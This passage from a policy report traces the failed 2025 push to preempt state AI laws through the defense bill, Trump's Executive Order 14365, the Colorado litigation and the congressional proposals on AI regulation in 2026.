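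Federal law ordinarily bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Sacks had ethics waivers, which permit such work when the government decides that the public interest justifies it. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that they were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance".

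Sacks denied that he was benefiting, saying on *All-In* that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts. He accused the Times in a post on X of moving to a new allegation each time he disproved one, and he hired a defamation law firm to write to the paper, which stood by its reporting. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of* quotes him as saying he had "debunked in detail" the accusations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders publicly defended him.

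The ethics office's approval bears on whether Sacks broke conflict-of-interest law, but preemption could still have made the companies he owned more valuable. By his own reasoning it would have, since he argued that state laws were especially hard on startups, and his firm invests in startups. This doesn't prove that money motivated him, because many people with no such holdings shared his view, but it made it easy for opponents to describe the measure as a favor to the industry. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest critics on the right, told NPR that the conflicts mattered less to him than Sacks's judgment about the risks of AI.

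### Opponents and supporters

Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, objected to the procedure and made no argument about AI. He told Politico that unrelated measures go into the defense bill "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it", and that in this case they did not. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* quotes him as saying, "I'm going to be opposed to that." His opposition was a serious problem for Scalise because Rogers was one of the four lawmakers in charge of the negotiations.

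Other Republicans disliked leaving a regulatory gap. Wittman sympathized with companies facing a "patchwork quilt" of state rules but did not want to remove those rules without a thoughtful framework to replace them. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who sits on the Senate committee, said that states looked after local concerns well and that Congress could borrow some of their ideas for a national policy. Both men might have supported preemption if it had come with a detailed federal standard.

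The populists would have been harder to satisfy. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said the provision would stop states from acting against deepfake pornography and protecting children online, work he credited mostly to Republican states. He conceded that some states probably had a "crazy regulation" or two but thought federalism could accommodate that, according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). He blamed Silicon Valley's lobbying money for the idea's revival. DeSantis called "sneaking it into the defense bill" an insult to voters, and Bannon told his podcast audience that its backers wanted to avoid a debate, NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reports. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected only on grounds of states' rights.

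At least one Republican critic softened her position. In June, Governor Sanders of Arkansas said the tax bill must not strip states of their right to regulate AI, and Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) listed her among the opponents in November. But when Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, asked her office about the plan, it replied that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and wanted to help protect Americans.

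Democrats appealed to both states' rights and hostility to large technology companies. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the measure a giveaway to Big Tech and said Congress had to let states lead because it had failed to produce its own legislation. In a letter on November 20, Markey and Warren (2025), the two Democratic senators from Massachusetts, asked Senate Democrats to oppose any version of the defense bill that contained the moratorium and reminded them that "Democrats have direct control" over whether it became law. The Congressional Progressive Caucus also officially opposed the provision after surveying its members.

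Most of the organized opposition came in letters to congressional leaders:

| Date | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Advocacy groups, unions and other organizations | More than 250 |
| November 24 | State lawmakers from 43 states | 280, later more than 290 |
| November 25 | Attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia | 36 |
| November 26 | House Democrats | 81 |

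The state lawmakers' letter had 103 Republican signatures (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). In the letter sent by the National Association of Attorneys General, attorneys general asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules instead of banning state ones. The signers included the attorneys general of Louisiana and Mississippi, the home states of Scalise and Wicker. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote separately that any federal law should be a floor, and urged Congress to keep the defense bill focused on defense (California Attorney General, 2025).

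Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), the letter from advocacy groups, cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security. The House Democrats cited the same poll. It is good evidence that the public wants AI rules, but someone who wants a strong federal law in place of state laws could give the same answer. More awkwardly for the industry, the House letter, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), pointed out that when California enacted SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased with the path the law created toward harmonization with the federal government, and Meta called the law a positive step.

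Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer". But the industry disagreed about tactics. In *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Nguyen that experienced lobbyists at companies like Google and Microsoft understood what Congress would accept, while Sacks and Andreessen refused to compromise. Calidas opposed preemption, but Nguyen found that some Washington operatives who favored it were also frustrated with how its leading backers had pursued it.

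### Why the attempt failed

Rogers's objection partly explains the defeat. Cantwell had led the Senate fight against the summer moratorium, and Pallone, the other Democrat among the four corners for AI, said at a hearing on November 19 that Congress must let states protect their residents. But the four-corners rule is only a custom, and Scalise and the White House kept pressing for more than a week after Rogers invoked it. They could have overridden him if they had been sure the bill would still pass.

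They could not be sure of that in the Senate, where the bill needed 60 votes. It eventually received 77, at least 24 of them from outside the 53-member Republican majority, so losing 18 would have blocked it. If Democrats had followed Markey and Warren, the bill would have failed. Nobody can know how many would have, since many Democrats dislike voting against military pay and programs. But Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, reported on December 1 that party leaders wouldn't let the AI dispute stop the bill from passing. Scalise said much the same when he retreated. PYMNTS quotes him as saying the defense bill was one "you have to build a separate coalition on".

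The Republican split made this problem worse, because supporters would have needed another Democratic vote for each Republican who refused to vote for preemption, and members of the defense committees in both chambers were resisting. The split also made it harder to blame Democrats for endangering the defense bill, because a Republican chairman was objecting too. Still, the split was probably not enough on its own to defeat the measure. Trump had endorsed it, most of its Republican critics in Congress had not promised to vote against the whole bill, and a united Democratic party could have stopped it without those critics.

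The lack of a published text probably lost the measure the supporters it most needed. Opponents organized even though secrecy so late in the process left them little time, and they could assume the worst about what the provision contained. Lawmakers such as Wittman and Rounds, who wanted to see a federal framework first, had nothing to examine. A published draft with real federal protections might also have won over some Democrats, but Republicans would have had to agree on those protections within two weeks.

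Nguyen gives more weight to the leak. She writes that the draft order came out during bipartisan negotiations and that many people saw it as an aggressive attempt to concentrate power under Sacks. The leak surely made compromise harder, since senators could see that the White House was preparing to punish states whatever Congress decided. But the main objections predated the leak. Schatz had denounced the provision two days earlier, Rogers's complaint was unrelated to the order, and Democrats had voted against the same idea in July.

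The order may have made it easier for Republican leaders to give up, because it gave Trump another way to act. Before they did, Everett reported that Trump might turn to executive action if Congress dropped the provision. By December 5, three people familiar with the matter had told Axios that the order was under consideration again.

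## The executive order and the fight over state laws in 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, with Sacks and Cruz beside him in the Oval Office. Its title, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", was milder than the leaked draft's, but the White House had kept nearly all of the draft's mechanisms. The opening section closely follows Sacks's arguments about the patchwork of 50 state regimes, ideological bias and interstate commerce, and singles out only one state law, Colorado's act.

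### What Trump ordered

The text published in the Federal Register (2025) kept the draft's AI Litigation Task Force, its threats to broadband money and other federal grants, and its tasks for the two commissions.

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish its list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with listed laws would lose the leftover broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

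The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the same March deadline for its statement on deceptive practices and truthful outputs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to start considering a disclosure standard within 90 days of the Commerce list's publication.

Finally, Sacks and the president's science adviser were to write a legislative proposal for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump told them not to propose preempting lawful state measures on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. He left room for other exceptions.

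The carve-outs were the most important change from the draft, and they answered some of the objections conservatives had raised in November. But they restrict only what the two advisers could propose to Congress. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues read the order as leaving state AI laws about children alone, yet nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over such a law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House said it wouldn't use the order to target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. Officials could still change their minds about this.

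The final version also enlarged Sacks's role. The draft's funding section had not mentioned his office, but the final one required agencies to consult him about their grants, which gave him a part in every operative section.

### Why an order cannot preempt state law

An executive order instructs federal officials. It can override state law only where Congress has given the president or an agency the power to do so, and Congress had passed no law granting that power for AI in general. If the Commerce Department lists a state law as onerous, the state can still enforce it, and a company that ignores it still risks a penalty. Under a preemption statute, the company could ask any court to dismiss the state's case.

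Each part of the order depends on the authority of the courts or Congress. The task force has to persuade judges, the agencies can add only the grant conditions that Congress allows, and the two commissions have to find support in statutes that Congress wrote without chatbots in mind. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order's text is consistent with his view, since it presents the measures as a stopgap until a national standard exists and asks for legislation to create one.

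### What the agencies produced

As of April 29, the Commerce Department had still not published the list, which was seven weeks overdue, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's note to clients. The delay also held up the broadband penalty, which applies only to states with listed laws, and the start of the FCC's 90 days, which begin at publication. In mid-June the Associated Press saw no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state.

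On July 1, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The commission could answer that the statute it enforces would preempt the state law, and that it is only explaining how it reads that statute. But a court would still have to agree that obeying the state law makes a company deceive its customers. It is hard to see how a bank would deceive applicants by adjusting its lending software to reduce racial disparities, since it tells them nothing false.

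The example was also out of date because Colorado had by July repealed the law that the FTC was discussing, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The statement was still only a proposal at the end of November.

### The Colorado case

The administration's one known court action against a state AI law began as a lawsuit by Musk's xAI. On April 9, 2026, the company asked a federal court in Denver to stop Colorado from enforcing its 2024 act, which was due to take effect on June 30. xAI argued that the act violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection.

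The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 and relied on equal protection alone. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) objected that companies would have to prevent even unintentional disparate impact. According to Cooper and colleagues, the government argues that developers could do this only by distorting their models' outputs, which would amount to discriminating by race or sex. The department also attacked an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Federal employment law has long made employers liable for disparate impact, so a court that accepted the department's argument about disparate impact might put much more than AI law in doubt.

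The government's complaint does not mention the act's effects on other states, so it leaves out the commerce argument that Sacks had put at the center of his case. The government's press release does not mention the task force. After *Ross*, government lawyers had good reason to prefer a different argument. But xAI had already made the commerce argument, so leaving it out doesn't prove that they thought it was weak.

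On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI act until two weeks after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had requested the pause jointly with xAI and the Justice Department. They expected the legislature to replace the act before its session ended in mid-May, StateScoop reported. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the court as blocking the act, but no judge ruled on the legal claims against it.

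On May 14 Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements, and thought that some or all of the lawsuit's claims might now be moot. LawFuel described the case as still technically active and said the pause also covers the new law. Weiser has until January 1, 2027, to write the new law's rules.

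Sacks could fairly count this as a victory, because the act he had called "probably the most excessive" in the country never took effect. It is less clear how much the federal government contributed. Polis had criticized the act since he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it because they could not agree on amendments. The June 30 deadline would have forced them to act or postpone it again in any case. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure in the final weeks, but the administration did not get a ruling it could use against other states. In California, a district court had ruled against xAI, refusing to suspend a law on disclosing AI training data while the company challenged it, and xAI appealed.

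### Utah and the meaning of "onerous"

Colorado's act was an easy test of Sacks's assurance that the administration would go after only "excessive and onerous" state laws, since even the governor who signed it had doubts. Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed, was a harder test. The bill, from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have imposed transparency requirements on large AI developers. It had little in common with the laws Sacks cited as excessive, since it concerned disclosure rather than discrimination, did not apply to startups, and came from a Republican-governed state.

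That opposition is hard to reconcile with the assurance, but it fits the order. In the opening section, Trump wrote of checking the "most onerous and excessive" state laws, but the task force's instruction is broader and covers any state AI law inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. For its list, the Commerce Department also had to examine disclosure requirements, at least where they might violate the First Amendment.

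It also fits Sacks's reasoning, since he at first objected to SB 53 mainly because other states would write their own versions. On that view, even a modest bill in Utah is objectionable because it would add another state's rules. The argument is coherent, but it would apply to almost any state law on AI developers, so legislators could not rely on moderation to avoid conflict with the administration. In the administration's defense, lobbying against a bill is much milder than suing a state or cutting its funding.

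### The search for a statute

The White House released its four-page legislative framework on March 20, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws, and for legislation to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. These subjects largely match Sacks's four Cs. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". It partly addressed the complaint that the administration had nothing to offer in place of state rules, but it was too short to settle the definitions on which preemption depends, and Congress still had to write a bill.

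Sacks left his post as adviser on March 26 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory panel that runs no programs. He predicted that Congress would pass a law "within months", but more than eight months later it had not. The order gives the consulting role to the special adviser for AI and crypto, so Sacks lost his formal place in carrying it out when he changed jobs. He kept a public role. When the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, he posted on X that no law should make models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still called him a Trump AI adviser.

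The White House also negotiated with Blackburn, whose change of mind had ended the 2025 moratorium. They discussed a trade in which Congress would preempt state AI laws and pass federal laws on child safety and deepfakes. This was close to what she had asked for in July 2025. The talks had produced no law by early December.

The most detailed proposal came from the House. On June 4 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would preempt some state laws for three years. In a Q&A, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) wrote that the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, the leading state laws on the safety of the most advanced models. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was receiving $15 million.

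This resembled the bargain that Dean Ball had proposed, but the draft's wording covered more than the sponsors' examples. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, and "development" meant everything a developer did before deployment. The draft could therefore override a state rule about the training data of a small medical model, even though such a rule has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. By Bullock's standard that Congress should preempt only as much as it regulates, the draft was too broad unless its federal duties were equally broad.

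Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, however, had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that some lawmakers in Trahan's state feared for its data privacy laws. On June 16, 203 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption. State legislators of both parties disliked preemption even though it now came with federal rules and a Democratic sponsor.

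In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate, narrower bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require transparency reports and outside audits from developers of the most advanced models. States could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The bill would leave in place states' generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses and people who use AI, and procurement rules. Unlike the June draft, it ties preemption to the subjects the federal rules would cover.

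Even this did not get a vote of the full House in the months that followed. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate that month, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced models on September 29, but its measures were voluntary. Like an executive order, a voluntary accord cannot preempt state law.

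### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Supporters of preemption had another must-pass bill available, the defense bill for fiscal 2027. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). No attempt to add preemption of state AI laws had become public by early December. A late or private effort would be easy to miss, however, because in 2025 Scalise announced his plan only after both chambers had passed their bills, and Republican leaders never published the text.

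There were good reasons not to try again. By custom, the four corners still had to consent, which required Democratic support. Democrats were about to take control of Congress and had little reason to make a concession in December that they could bargain over in January.

### State laws and the new Congress

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously, and by mid-June the bill was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature. It follows California and New York in requiring developers of large models to plan against catastrophes, and also requires an independent auditor to check whether they follow their plans. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's order, saying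 Illinois is "pretty independent". Virginia more cautiously told state officials to study whether outside auditing would work. A growing number of states, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, restricted how chatbots may deal with children.

The same report found that legislators had moved away from broad laws like Colorado's toward narrower ones. It attributes this mostly to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as too hard on the industry. Utah's experience suggests that federal pressure may also have played a part, but the order probably did not deter states in general, since legislation continued to grow.

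Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In June, Axios expected that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Trahan has since moved toward the critics in her party. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption", which lets states go further than the federal minimum. Alvarez had recommended this arrangement in 2025.

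A federal floor would leave in place much of the patchwork of state laws that Sacks objected to, and it would create new disputes. If the federal law required a yearly audit and a state required quarterly reports without an audit, somebody would have to decide which was more protective. Broadband Breakfast lists that among the open questions.

Trump keeps his veto, so any federal standard in the next two years will need either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the midterms could lead to a federal standard. In early December 2026, a year after Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws.
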